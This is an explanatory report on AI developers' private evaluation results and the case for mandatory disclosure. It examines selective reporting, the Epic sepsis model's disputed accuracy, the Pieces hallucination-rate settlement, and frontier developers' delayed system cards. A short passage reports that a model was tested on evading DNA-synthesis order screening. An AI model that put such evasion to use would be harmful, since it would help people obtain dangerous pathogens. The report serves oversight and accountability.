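# Developer-held AI evaluation results and the case for mandatory disclosure

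## What do AI developers know from their own tests that others cannot see?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems test them before release and often afterwards. These tests, called evaluations, are structured checks of what a system can do, how accurately it does it, or how safely it behaves. The developer normally runs most of them and decides who sees the results. A hospital that buys software to predict which patients will deteriorate, or a person who asks a chatbot about a medicine, mostly sees the figures the developer chose to publish. California and the European Union now require some disclosure, and people who work on AI policy disagree about whether governments should require much more.

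Most of the evidence in that dispute concerns clinical prediction models and frontier models. Clinical prediction models use a patient's records to estimate a risk, such as the chance of dying within a month. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the companies that train them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, are called frontier developers. Medical statisticians have argued for decades about how to test prediction models, whereas testing frontier models for danger is much newer.

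### What a test leaves behind

Outsiders see an evaluation's headline score, such as 82% of questions correct. The developer also has the method (the questions, the grading rules, the version of the model, and the tools it could use), the sample size, any runs it threw away, and the raw outputs (every answer the model gave).

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard with 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Its examples include a made-up model whose scores vary widely with how it is tested. Under standard conditions, the model averages 47.3% on a test, and its best run reaches 68.8%. With extra software around it, looser limits on time and length, and the best of five attempts, the average rises to 63.7% and the top score to 81.9%. A company could truthfully cite 81.9% to advertise the model's ability or 47.3% to argue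 that it was harmless. McCaslin and colleagues expect that readers will usually need both the mean and the maximum, because a single dangerous answer can matter more than many harmless ones.

These numbers are more reliable when the sample is larger. If a model gets half of 48 questions right, the usual 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. With 1,000 questions, it is about 3 points.

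The harm from discarded test runs is harder to see. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) describes how medical researchers can be tempted to keep drawing new random slices of patient data for testing until the score looks good. Suppose a system's long-run score is 70% and single tests scatter around that with a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the best of twenty tests will score about 79%. A developer that publishes only that test reports a real result but misleads readers. This is selective reporting, which means publishing some results and not others in a way that changes the reader's conclusion.

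Outsiders rarely get enough detail to check published test results. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) assembled about 100,000 published results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions that many developers share. The results covered 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, and 96.5% of these lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. In the 180 cases where a developer and an outside party had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings and the outsiders' entries contained about a sixth of them. Some settings may be missing because the database relies partly on leaderboards and volunteers. Only one party had reported anything for 98.2% of the pairings of model and benchmark, so few results could be checked against another source. Where more than one organisation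 had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases.

### Accuracy figures in medicine

Developers of clinical models usually summarise accuracy with the AUC, or "area under the curve". If one patient who had the outcome and one who did not are picked at random, the AUC is the chance that the model gave the first patient the higher risk. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) works through a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. Its AUC is 0.81, so it ranks about 81 of every 100 such pairs correctly. What counts as a high AUC depends on the field. It might be 0.8 where strong predictors exist, or 0.6 where prediction is hard.

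A reader cannot interpret an AUC without knowing which patients it was measured on. In internal validation, the developer measures accuracy itself, on data it chose, and often on the data it used to build the model. Collins and colleagues show that the crudest version, which tests a model on the same patients used to build it, can overstate accuracy. They drew repeated samples from a trial of 20,207 trauma patients, built a new model on each sample and tested it on that sample. A model built on the whole trial had an AUC of 0.815. Models built on small samples had AUCs from 0.7 to just under 1, and their average was well above the whole-trial figure. A developer can estimate this excess by resampling the data and then subtract it, and Collins and colleagues accept that a careful internal validation on a large, representative dataset might be enough for a while. But a hospital that sees only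 the final AUC cannot tell which method the developer used.

External validation means that someone else repeats the measurement on data the developer did not choose. If a vendor reports 0.85 and a hospital finds 0.70 among its own patients, the model ranks 30 in 100 pairs of patients in the wrong order instead of 15. The best-known dispute over a vendor's figures, about the Epic Sepsis Model, concerned such a gap. Statisticians often use the term more loosely. Riley and colleagues require only that the data are relevant and were not used to build the model, so a developer can fairly call its own second test external, and readers of a brochure need to check who ran the test.

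Even a sound AUC shows only how well a model ranks cases, not whether its predicted probabilities are accurate. Riley and colleagues built their heart-attack model on 2,188 patients and applied it to 38,642 others from the same trial. The model still ranked patients well, but its probabilities were less reliable. Where it put the risk of death above 0.3, the real risk was between 0.05 and 0.3 lower. They point out that a common way of plotting predicted against actual risk, with patients sorted into ten equal groups, would have hidden most of this error, because nine of the ten groups fall below a predicted risk of 0.2.

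A deployer, the organisation that puts a system into use, has to choose the level of predicted risk at which staff will act. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags at that threshold, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. Raising the threshold lowers sensitivity and raises specificity. *The PROgnostic ModEl for chronic lung disease (PRO-MEL)* reports these figures for a model that predicts death within a year. At a threshold of 0.10, sensitivity is 76% and specificity is 68%; at 0.30, they are 37% and 95%. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 will die, the lower threshold flags 76 of those 100 and raises 288 false alarms, while the higher one flags 37 and raises 45. The AUC is 0.77 in both cases because it summarises performance across all thresholds. A vendor that quoted 76% sensitivity alongside 95% specificity would mislead buyers, because the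 model does not achieve both at the same threshold.

### What frontier developers publish

Frontier developers report their tests mainly in system cards, also called model cards, which are public documents about a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with different safeguards, is over 200 pages long and covers subjects from coding to election integrity. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house, with some external testing. Developers also revise cards after publication. The change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a correction, dated 19 days after release, to the model's scores on a health test because OpenAI had misconfigured the earlier run. An outsider who repeated the test might have got a different score, but only OpenAI could have found the faulty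 setting.

The most contested part of a card is the dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could materially help someone cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Each developer's safety framework sets out published rules for which results trigger which safeguards. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic reports that the model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic treats any score above 0.80 as notable. On a virology exam with images, the model scored 0.58, compared with an expert average of 0.221. On a test of evading the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on orders, it met every criterion for one of ten pathogens, but it needed to do so for all ten to reach even the "low concern" level. Anthropic concluded that the model may be able to give significant help with known weapons to people with basic technical training,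 and kept the matching safeguards in place. Two days later, OpenAI reported that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability under OpenAI's own framework.

Changing how a test is run can change which model scores higher. Anthropic's card reports that the company had recently updated the way it runs the virology exam. Under the old version, an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, scored 0.59 and another, Claude Mythos 5, scored 0.56. Under the new version, they scored 0.55 and 0.59. Anthropic does not regard the differences as meaningful, and it is probably right, but readers can judge that only because the company published both sets of scores.

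### What a developer can withhold, and from whom

A developer can keep back four different things, and outsiders lose something different with each.

- The existence of the test. Nobody can ask for a result without knowing that there is one.
- The result. Outsiders know that the developer looked, and can at least press for an answer.
- The method. Outsiders have a number but cannot interpret it properly or repeat the test.
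- The underlying data, such as patient-level predictions or full transcripts. Outsiders can follow the reasoning but have to trust that the developer graded and counted correctly.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, set out a similar scale for what a company might tell outside evaluators about its internal tests. The lowest step is bare assertions about the runs, the next is the method, sample size and margins of error, and the highest is full reports and transcripts. The scale covers only tests that the company has acknowledged, so complete silence falls below its lowest step. Their example of the minimum is OpenAI's assurance to METR, an independent evaluation organisation, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. From this assurance, METR learned that internal results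 existed and roughly what they showed, but it got no score to compare with its own.

People outside the developer also want different things from evaluation results. Deployers need to know whether a system will work where they plan to use it. Regulators must decide whether to intervene, and independent researchers want to repeat the test or pool its results with others. The public includes the patients and users who bear the consequences, and most of them will never read a system card. When Reuel and colleagues interviewed people who use evaluation results, nearly all the technical evaluators raised the problem of re-running a test, while every policy participant brought up who had reported the score.

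Competitors are the remaining audience, and the one developers have a commercial reason to keep results from. Charnock and colleagues warn that detailed disclosure about a model can expose training choices that competitors could copy, and that full transcripts of dangerous-capability tests might contain information hazards, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm if published. Anything a developer publishes for patients can also be read by competitors and attackers. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and print that body's statement about them.

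Withholding the same test result can harm all five audiences in different ways. Suppose a company sells a model that reads emergency-department notes and flags patients who may be having a stroke. Its AUC was 0.88 in the company's main test but 0.64 in a test on patients who spoke through an interpreter, and the company tells nobody about the second test. A hospital in a district with many recent immigrants buys the model, and its nurses become less watchful with patients who aren't flagged. Those patients don't know that they should insist on seeing a doctor. The regulator has no reason to investigate, and if four other vendors have privately found the same weakness, it cannot see the pattern. A researcher includes the 0.88 in a review of stroke software, which then overstates how well these products work. A rival company that ran the interpreter test, got 0.70 and published it loses the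 hospital's contract, although its model would have served these patients better.

Reformers have proposed three remedies. Under compelled publication, the law requires developers to publish their evaluation results. Under confidential regulator access, developers show their results, by duty or by agreement, to a public authority that does not publish them. Under third-party replication, an independent party repeats the developer's test, or runs an equivalent one, to check the reported result.

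## What happened when hospitals relied on vendors' own accuracy figures?

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. About one in three people who die in US hospitals has it, and doctors save more patients when they start antibiotics and fluids early. But the early symptoms are vague, and doctors often can't tell which infected patients can go home and which need intensive care. Hospitals therefore want software that detects sepsis before their staff do.

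Epic Systems, whose electronic record software runs in more than half of US hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model is a logistic regression, a formula that weights items in a patient's record and turns the total into a risk score. Epic built it on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. It scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes, and the hospital chooses the score at which staff receive an alert. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8. By 2021, 170 customers with hundreds of hospitals were using the model.

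### What Epic told its customers

Epic's documentation listed an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic kept its accuracy figures and its account of the model's training on UserWeb, a website for its customers. Epic also said that hospital administrators could see the full formula and its inputs on their own systems. Hospitals that used the model therefore had access to much more than the headline figure, while patients and most outside researchers had no access to the documentation. The restriction has lasted, and Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) had to mark Epic's accuracy documents as requiring institutional access when they cited them in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

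Karandeep Singh, who chaired a University of Michigan committee on the use of machine learning in its hospitals, told Contagion that a reader can't know how far to trust a confidential information sheet when the developer alone decides what to test and report (*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Tool Raises Questions About Proprietary Tools*, 2021). Hospitals may also have had a financial reason to adopt the software. The news site STAT reported in July 2021 that Epic gave financial incentives to hospitals that used its algorithms, according to *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

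One outside study, *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (2019), had rated the model moderately accurate across five hospitals, and better than the warning score those hospitals already used. But it was a study from Michigan that drew national attention.

### The Michigan test

Andrew Wong, Singh and others at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* in June 2021. They analysed the scores that Epic's model had already produced for 27,697 adult patients over 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those hospitalisations (7%). The model's AUC was 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.64). If each patient with sepsis is paired with one without, the model gave the higher score to the patient without sepsis in about 37 of every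 100 pairs, whereas Epic's figures implied between 17 and 24.

Michigan's hospital sent alerts at a score of 6 or more, a threshold with 33% sensitivity and 83% specificity. In 1,000 hospitalisations with the same 7% rate of sepsis, the alerts would catch about 23 of the 70 sepsis cases and miss about 47. They would also go off in about 158 of the 930 hospitalisations without sepsis.

| | Sepsis (70) | No sepsis (930) |
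|---|---|---|
| Alert | 23 | 158 |
| No alert | 47 | 772 |

Staff would receive 181 alerts, about one in eight of them correct, and the model would miss two-thirds of the patients it was meant to find. Healthcare Innovation reported the team's estimate that if clinicians reassessed a patient every time the score passed 6, rather than only the first time, they would have to assess 109 patients to find one who would develop sepsis in the next four hours.

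An alert is most useful when the doctor has not already noticed the problem. The Michigan team approximated this by checking whether patients had received antibiotics within three hours of sepsis beginning. The model flagged 183 patients who had not, or 7% of all patients with sepsis. It missed another 1,709 patients with sepsis, about 60% of whom got timely antibiotics, so roughly 680 were both missed by the model and treated late. The model therefore flagged about a fifth of the roughly 860 patients whose treatment was late. It sent alerts on 6,971 hospitalisations in total, or about 38 for each late-treated patient it flagged.

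The study showed that a hospital expecting an AUC near 0.8 would have misjudged how much its staff could rely on the alerts. It was retrospective, so it could not determine whether any patients died because a hospital trusted the model.

### Why the figures differed

Most of the dispute is about what counts as sepsis and when it starts. Singh explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had counted patients as septic if hospitals billed for sepsis. Hospitals and departments bill differently, so billing codes are an unreliable record of who had sepsis. Epic had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests.

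Epic's definition of sepsis means that the model's predictions count as correct when they agree with the clinicians, even if the clinicians are late or wrong. Suppose a patient becomes septic at 8 a.m. and a doctor first notices at 2 p.m. Epic's definition puts the onset at 2 p.m., so a high score at 1 p.m. counts as an hour's warning, although the patient has been septic for five hours. If no one ever recognises the sepsis and the hospital never bills for it, the patient counts as healthy and a low score counts as correct.

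The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Patients counted as septic if they met the CDC's surveillance criteria, or if they had a diagnosis code together with two signs of inflammation and one of organ failure within six hours of one another. Singh said that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis" and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of onset. He considered Epic's definition imprecise and not very meaningful clinically, but he asked people on Twitter to stop "dunking" on the company. None of the published studies shows that Epic had measured an AUC near 0.63 and hidden it. The company's reported result was correct under its own definition and timing, but a hospital reading "0.76 to 0.83" would have needed to know both to see how little it could learn from the figure about early warning.

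Clinicians' decisions can also get into a model's inputs. The Epic model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection, so the order raises the score, which then reflects the doctor's own suspicion. Researchers call this label leakage. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured its effect using 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time discarding more of the scores from late in a patient's stay. They looked for four signs of treatment: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures and tests for lactate, a chemical that builds up in the blood of very sick patients.

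| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise the 0.87, which is higher than any figure Epic claimed. Yet the model did no better than chance before clinicians had begun to act. The middle row corresponds to the method of the 2021 study. Even that method overstated the model's performance, because in 85% of the sepsis cases clinicians had ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria.

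Leakage probably doesn't account for the whole drop. Any model has less data to use early in a stay. The median patient with sepsis had 22 clinical orders on file when treatment began and 79 by the time the criteria were met. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about what doctors had ordered. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, so part of the problem is that sepsis is very hard to predict at that stage by any method. The Epic model's AUC fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, which suggests that it depended more on clinicians' behaviour.

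### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the 2021 study on several grounds, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had used a hypothetical configuration with a low threshold, which might suit a rapid-response team that wants to flag more possible cases, but that ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. It said hospitals had to tune the model before using it. It also said that the model would probably have identified the 183 patients and that clinicians might otherwise have missed them.

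The argument about the threshold is the weakest. Michigan's hospital operations committee had chosen a threshold of six for real alerts, which was within Epic's recommended range. A higher threshold would have prevented some of the 158 false alarms but missed more cases, and it could not have changed the AUC, which covers every threshold.

Tuning is a better answer if it means refitting the formula to a hospital's own patients, which can raise the AUC. But Epic seems to have made this its standard advice only later. In October 2022, STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* described company documents in which Epic recommended training the model on a hospital's own data before clinical use, and called this a major shift.

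Epic's best evidence concerns patient outcomes. In 2021 it cited a study of about 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked the model to a 4% reduction in deaths among patients with sepsis. After the 2024 study appeared, a spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*) that other organisations had published reductions of 44% in the odds of dying from sepsis and antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner, with no increase in antibiotic use. If those effects are real, they matter more than an AUC. A mediocre alert could still help if a pharmacist acted on it quickly. But hospitals that introduce an alert often change their sepsis procedures at the same time, so the software may have contributed little to a fall in deaths. Kamran and colleagues also cite a study by Burgin and others that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics.

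### The same model in different hospitals

Michigan Medicine is a large academic centre with very sick patients, so its result might not hold elsewhere. In a follow-up study, researchers at Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University and Washington University tested the model at nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters between January 2020 and June 2022. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reported that the model performed worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in patients who are already very ill, and that such models may be most useful in hospitals with healthier patients.

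The original research letter did not give each hospital's AUC in a usable form, so Patel and colleagues obtained the figures from the researchers who wrote it. The AUCs at the nine hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range. The two hospitals where about 12% of encounters involved sepsis had AUCs of 0.54 and 0.56, while one with a 4% rate had 0.72.

Some hospitals elsewhere did see the accuracy Epic claimed. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84 for the original model, run in the background at four health systems. A customer could not tell from Epic's claim whether its own hospital would get similar results. The three organisations whose data Epic used to build the model were anonymous, so a hospital could not easily compare its patients with theirs.

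### The revised model

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model that changed the features outside researchers had criticised. The new version replaced logistic regression with a gradient-boosted tree model, which combines many small decision rules. It also adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and allowed each hospital to tune the model on its own records.

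Wong, Currey and colleagues found that the new version performed better than the original at every site and every threshold. Across 227,091 encounters at the four systems, each of which had tuned the model first, its AUCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. They were still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had shown any sign of suspecting sepsis. Epic's own tests at three sites had given 0.83 to 0.86, so in this case the vendor's figures were, if anything, low. Readers cannot look those figures up, however, because the journal article's source for them is a Microsoft Teams meeting with two people from Epic in February 2025.

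Michigan took part again, which allows a rough comparison with 2021, although the two studies defined sepsis differently. At the same specificity, 83%, the new version caught 60% of septic patients instead of 33%, but only 13% of its alerts were right. The 60% figure also excludes 30% of Michigan's patients with sepsis, who had become septic within the first hour of care. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from that hour if the hospital did not yet have a blood count, because the model is erratic without one. If the excluded patients had been counted as missed, sensitivity would have been about 42%.

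Tufts Medicine, a three-hospital system in the Boston area, tested the new version without local tuning. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, analysed 31,951 hospitalisations in two ways. The usual method takes each patient's highest score from the eight hours before sepsis, or from the whole stay for patients who never develop it. This gave an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. The other method checks, hour by hour, whether a patient's recent score predicts sepsis in the next eight hours. It gave an AUC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one.

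The usual method produces a higher figure partly because it ignores early false alarms for patients who become septic days later. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home within hours, which leaves less time for false alarms. The hour-by-hour method is closer to what a nurse experiences, though its results depend on the time window the researchers choose. Many hospitals mute repeat alerts to spare their staff, and when Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the AUC dropped to 0.53. They suspect that an early false alarm often mutes a useful later alert.

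The definition of sepsis also matters. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* tested a locally trained vendor model and found an AUC of 0.89 under the definition used in training, but weaker results under others. The median warning time was 3.4 hours.

In August 2025, Epic counted more than 100 organisations still using the original model and 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, using the new one for live predictions.

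### Pieces Technologies and its hallucination rate

The Epic dispute concerned a standard statistic, but vendors of generative AI often have to invent their own measures of accuracy, and outsiders may not know what these mean. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that reads patient records and drafts summaries and notes for hospital staff. Such systems sometimes hallucinate, meaning they produce false or misleading statements. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, Pieces advertised a rate below 0.001% for "critical" hallucinations and below 1 per 100,000 for "severe" ones, which is the same threshold.

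A rate like that means little until the vendor explains what it counted. Pieces had announced that its software had written more than 5.4 million inpatient summaries. If the rate is per summary, fewer than 54 summaries contained a severe hallucination. If it is per statement, and a typical summary contains 50 statements, up to 2,700 summaries could contain one. A buyer would also want to know what makes a hallucination "severe", who checked for them and how many outputs they read. Even a reviewer who found no severe hallucinations would need to check about 300,000 outputs to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1 in 100,000.

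At least four major Texas hospitals had used Pieces' software. The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated the company and announced a settlement on 18 September 2024. His press release, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024), alleged that Pieces had made false and misleading statements about its products' accuracy before deploying them at the hospitals. His office considered the advertised rates "likely inaccurate" and said that they may have broken the state's law against deceptive trade practices.

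The agreement requires Pieces either to state clearly in its advertising what its accuracy measures mean or, as Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* explains, to have a third-party auditor substantiate them. It lasts five years, though the attorney general's office can end it after one year on request. It included no financial settlement.

Pieces denies any wrongdoing. It told the HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately, that the agreement dealt only with that rate, and that the press release misrepresented the agreement. The company also said that the agreement does not mention safety. Both accounts are compatible with the known facts, because the state never proved its allegation and the agreement did not establish the true rate. The case is an early example of a government using ordinary consumer-protection law to make an AI vendor explain an accuracy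 figure. The attorney general asked for a definition or an audit, but did not require the company to publish its test results.

### How typical are these cases?

Epic's other products are a useful comparison because the same company produced all the claims. Patel and colleagues collected 22 studies in which outside researchers tested Epic's prediction tools on more than 2.3 million patients. They could pool at least two studies for five of the tools.

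| Tool | AUC reported by Epic | Pooled AUC in outside tests | Lowest and highest outside result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration (intensive care or death) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Sepsis, original version | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |

Every pooled result is below Epic's figure, though the gap for the deterioration index is negligible. Singh's group had also tested that tool and found it as good as Epic said. The gap for the end-of-life tool is less damning than it looks, because two of the three studies covered only cancer patients, who resemble one another more than patients in general do and are therefore harder to rank. The third study covered a broader group, adults of 65 and over, and found an AUC of 0.82, which is much closer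 to Epic's 0.89 but still below it. Patel and colleagues name several possible causes for the shortfalls, including models fitted too closely to the data Epic used to build them and changes in patients over time. They add that these problems affect other vendors too.

The spread within each row may matter more to a buyer than the average. A hospital that installed the readmission tool could have seen results near 0.76 or, for one group of patients on intravenous antibiotics at home, near 0.51. The published studies may also be unrepresentative. Patel and colleagues worry that researchers with poor results are less likely to publish them, which would make the pooled figures too high. The figures could also be too low, because a study that contradicts a famous vendor attracts attention.

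Documentation for such tools tends to lack detail. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, described a study of widely used clinical models, which found that the models' background documents contained little information about whether anyone had tested the models for fairness, long-term reliability or usefulness. Nigam Shah, who co-wrote the study, mentioned the sepsis model as an example of the consequences.

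*Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) found no published clinical validation data for 226 of 521 AI medical devices (43%) authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) examined the public summaries for 903 such devices. The summaries reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56%). For another 218, the summary stated that no such study had taken place.

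In Europe, a growing share of AI products for radiology have peer-reviewed evidence behind them. Products sold in the European Union need a CE mark, which shows that they meet its safety rules. In 2020, researchers found peer-reviewed evidence for only 36 of 100 CE-marked AI products for radiology. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen et al., 2025) repeated the exercise for the 173 products on the market in 2023 and found such evidence for 66%, but fewer than half of the papers were independent of the vendors.

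These audits can mislead in both directions. A device without published evidence may still have gone through tests that only the regulator saw. The audits also leave out software that never goes through device regulation, including many models that hospitals use every day. Federal rules on clinical software determine which products fall outside that process. When MedCity News (2021) surveyed hospitals about algorithms for predicting the diagnosis or course of Covid-19, several were using them, though the FDA had cleared none.

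A hospital can protect itself by testing a model on its own patients before switching on the alerts. *Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) reports that about 65% of hospitals in a 2023 national survey used predictive models, mostly from the company that supplied their record software. Of those hospitals, 61% had checked accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias. These figures are self-reported, and a "yes" could mean a study as careful as Michigan's or a quick look at a few weeks of alerts.

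Testing also takes people and data that smaller hospitals may lack. Epic recommends at least 35,000 hospital or emergency encounters for tuning the new sepsis model. Michigan Medicine needed more than ten months to accumulate the 38,455 hospitalisations in its first study, and a rural hospital could need many years. In an editorial published with that study, doctors from the University of California, San Francisco and Kaiser Permanente urged health systems to employ data scientists for this work. They also expected local testing to become impractical for many hospitals as models grew more complex. Developers, they argued, would then have to publish how their models performed, with which variables and in which settings, or supply code and data on request so that others could test them.

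## What do frontier developers' system cards leave out?

Epic kept its accuracy figures on a website for customers, while frontier developers put theirs in public system cards. Anyone can therefore read more about a new chatbot than most researchers could about Epic's sepsis model. But for years developers published these cards mainly by choice, and some released a model weeks before its card or without one.

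### Missing and late cards

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, calling it the company's most capable model yet, but did not publish a system card. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) describes the promises this appeared to break. At the White House in July 2023, Google and other companies pledged to publish a report on every major release more powerful than the best existing models. The reports were to include dangerous-capability evaluations, as far as it was responsible to publish them. Google made similar promises under a G7 code in October 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The Seoul text made exceptions for details that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit.

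Google did not rely on those exceptions. It told Fortune on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming". It did not answer when Fortune asked whether the British or US government testing institutes had examined the model. Google also called the release experimental and said that a card would come with general availability. That is a weak excuse, because any Gemini user could try the model within days of launch.

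Google published a six-page card about three weeks after the model's March launch, and fuller documents later that spring. In the fuller documents, it disclosed that the model had passed its early-warning threshold for helping with cyberattacks, though not the level at which its safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. Outsiders would have wanted to know that at launch. British lawmakers later criticized Google for the delay, as Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) noted, and Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

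OpenAI had also been late. Nolan and Kahn point out that it published the card for Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks after releasing the tool. In April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 to software developers and said there would be no card because the model was not a frontier model. This was a fair reading of the White House pledge, which covered only models that advanced the state of the art, since OpenAI already had stronger reasoning models. But it meant that businesses about to build products on GPT-4.1 had no card to consult. A less capable model can still behave worse, and outside researchers soon reported that, after fine-tuning on insecure code, GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers more often than its predecessor. In May OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT and opened a web page of safety test results that included the model's scores on refusals, jailbreaks and factual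 errors, which is much less than a card contains.

The third case is harder to judge. On 5 March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and the more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro, but its system card covered only the Thinking version. Critics complained that OpenAI had released what was probably the world's best model for some risky tasks, including biological research, without publishing any safety test results for it. They then corrected themselves, because Pro is probably the same model run with more computation, making several attempts at a problem and picking the best one. OpenAI had handled Pro versions this way since o3-pro in 2025, when it said the o3 card applied because the underlying model was the same. It has not said so explicitly for the later Pro versions, though its documentation implies it.

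The critics still thought OpenAI should test the Pro versions, and OpenAI's practice gives them some support. For GPT-5, it treated results from the ordinary version as "strong proxies" for Pro and mostly did not repeat the tests. It made an exception for biology, because the ordinary version was close to a threshold and extra computation might have pushed Pro over it. The critics had noticed the problem after accidentally spending $6,000 on a biology benchmark with GPT-5.2 Pro, which did considerably better than they expected from the ordinary version. They considered catastrophic misuse of GPT-5.4 Pro very unlikely, mostly because OpenAI's filters would also cover it. OpenAI could have answered most of the complaint with a paragraph in the Thinking card explaining which tests it had repeated with Pro and why it had skipped the others.

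### What the published cards contain

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares the main developers' system cards as they stood on 3 June 2026. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published newer cards.

| | Anthropic (Opus 4.7) | OpenAI (GPT-5.5) | Google (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Meta (Muse Spark) | xAI (Grok 4.1) |
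|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of sample sizes | 11 biology and chemistry experts; 1,507 software-vulnerability tasks | 350 virology questions; 20 internal research problems | 50 cyber challenges; 5 AI research tasks | Up to 30 attempts per challenge on one cyber test | None listed |
| Same version tested and released? | Yes | Yes | No, but Google described the later changes | Yes | Not stated |
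| Outside testers | UK AI Security Institute | UK and US government institutes, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Eight firms, including Apollo Research and Irregular | None named |
| Who controls what testers publish? | Anthropic reviews it first | OpenAI must approve results from before release | Google writes the summary | Not stated | Not stated |

Some of these tests are very small. OpenAI's 20 research problems are real bottlenecks that each delayed its staff by at least a day, so they are more realistic than exam questions. But a score of 50% on them would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, compared with about 5 for the 350 virology questions.

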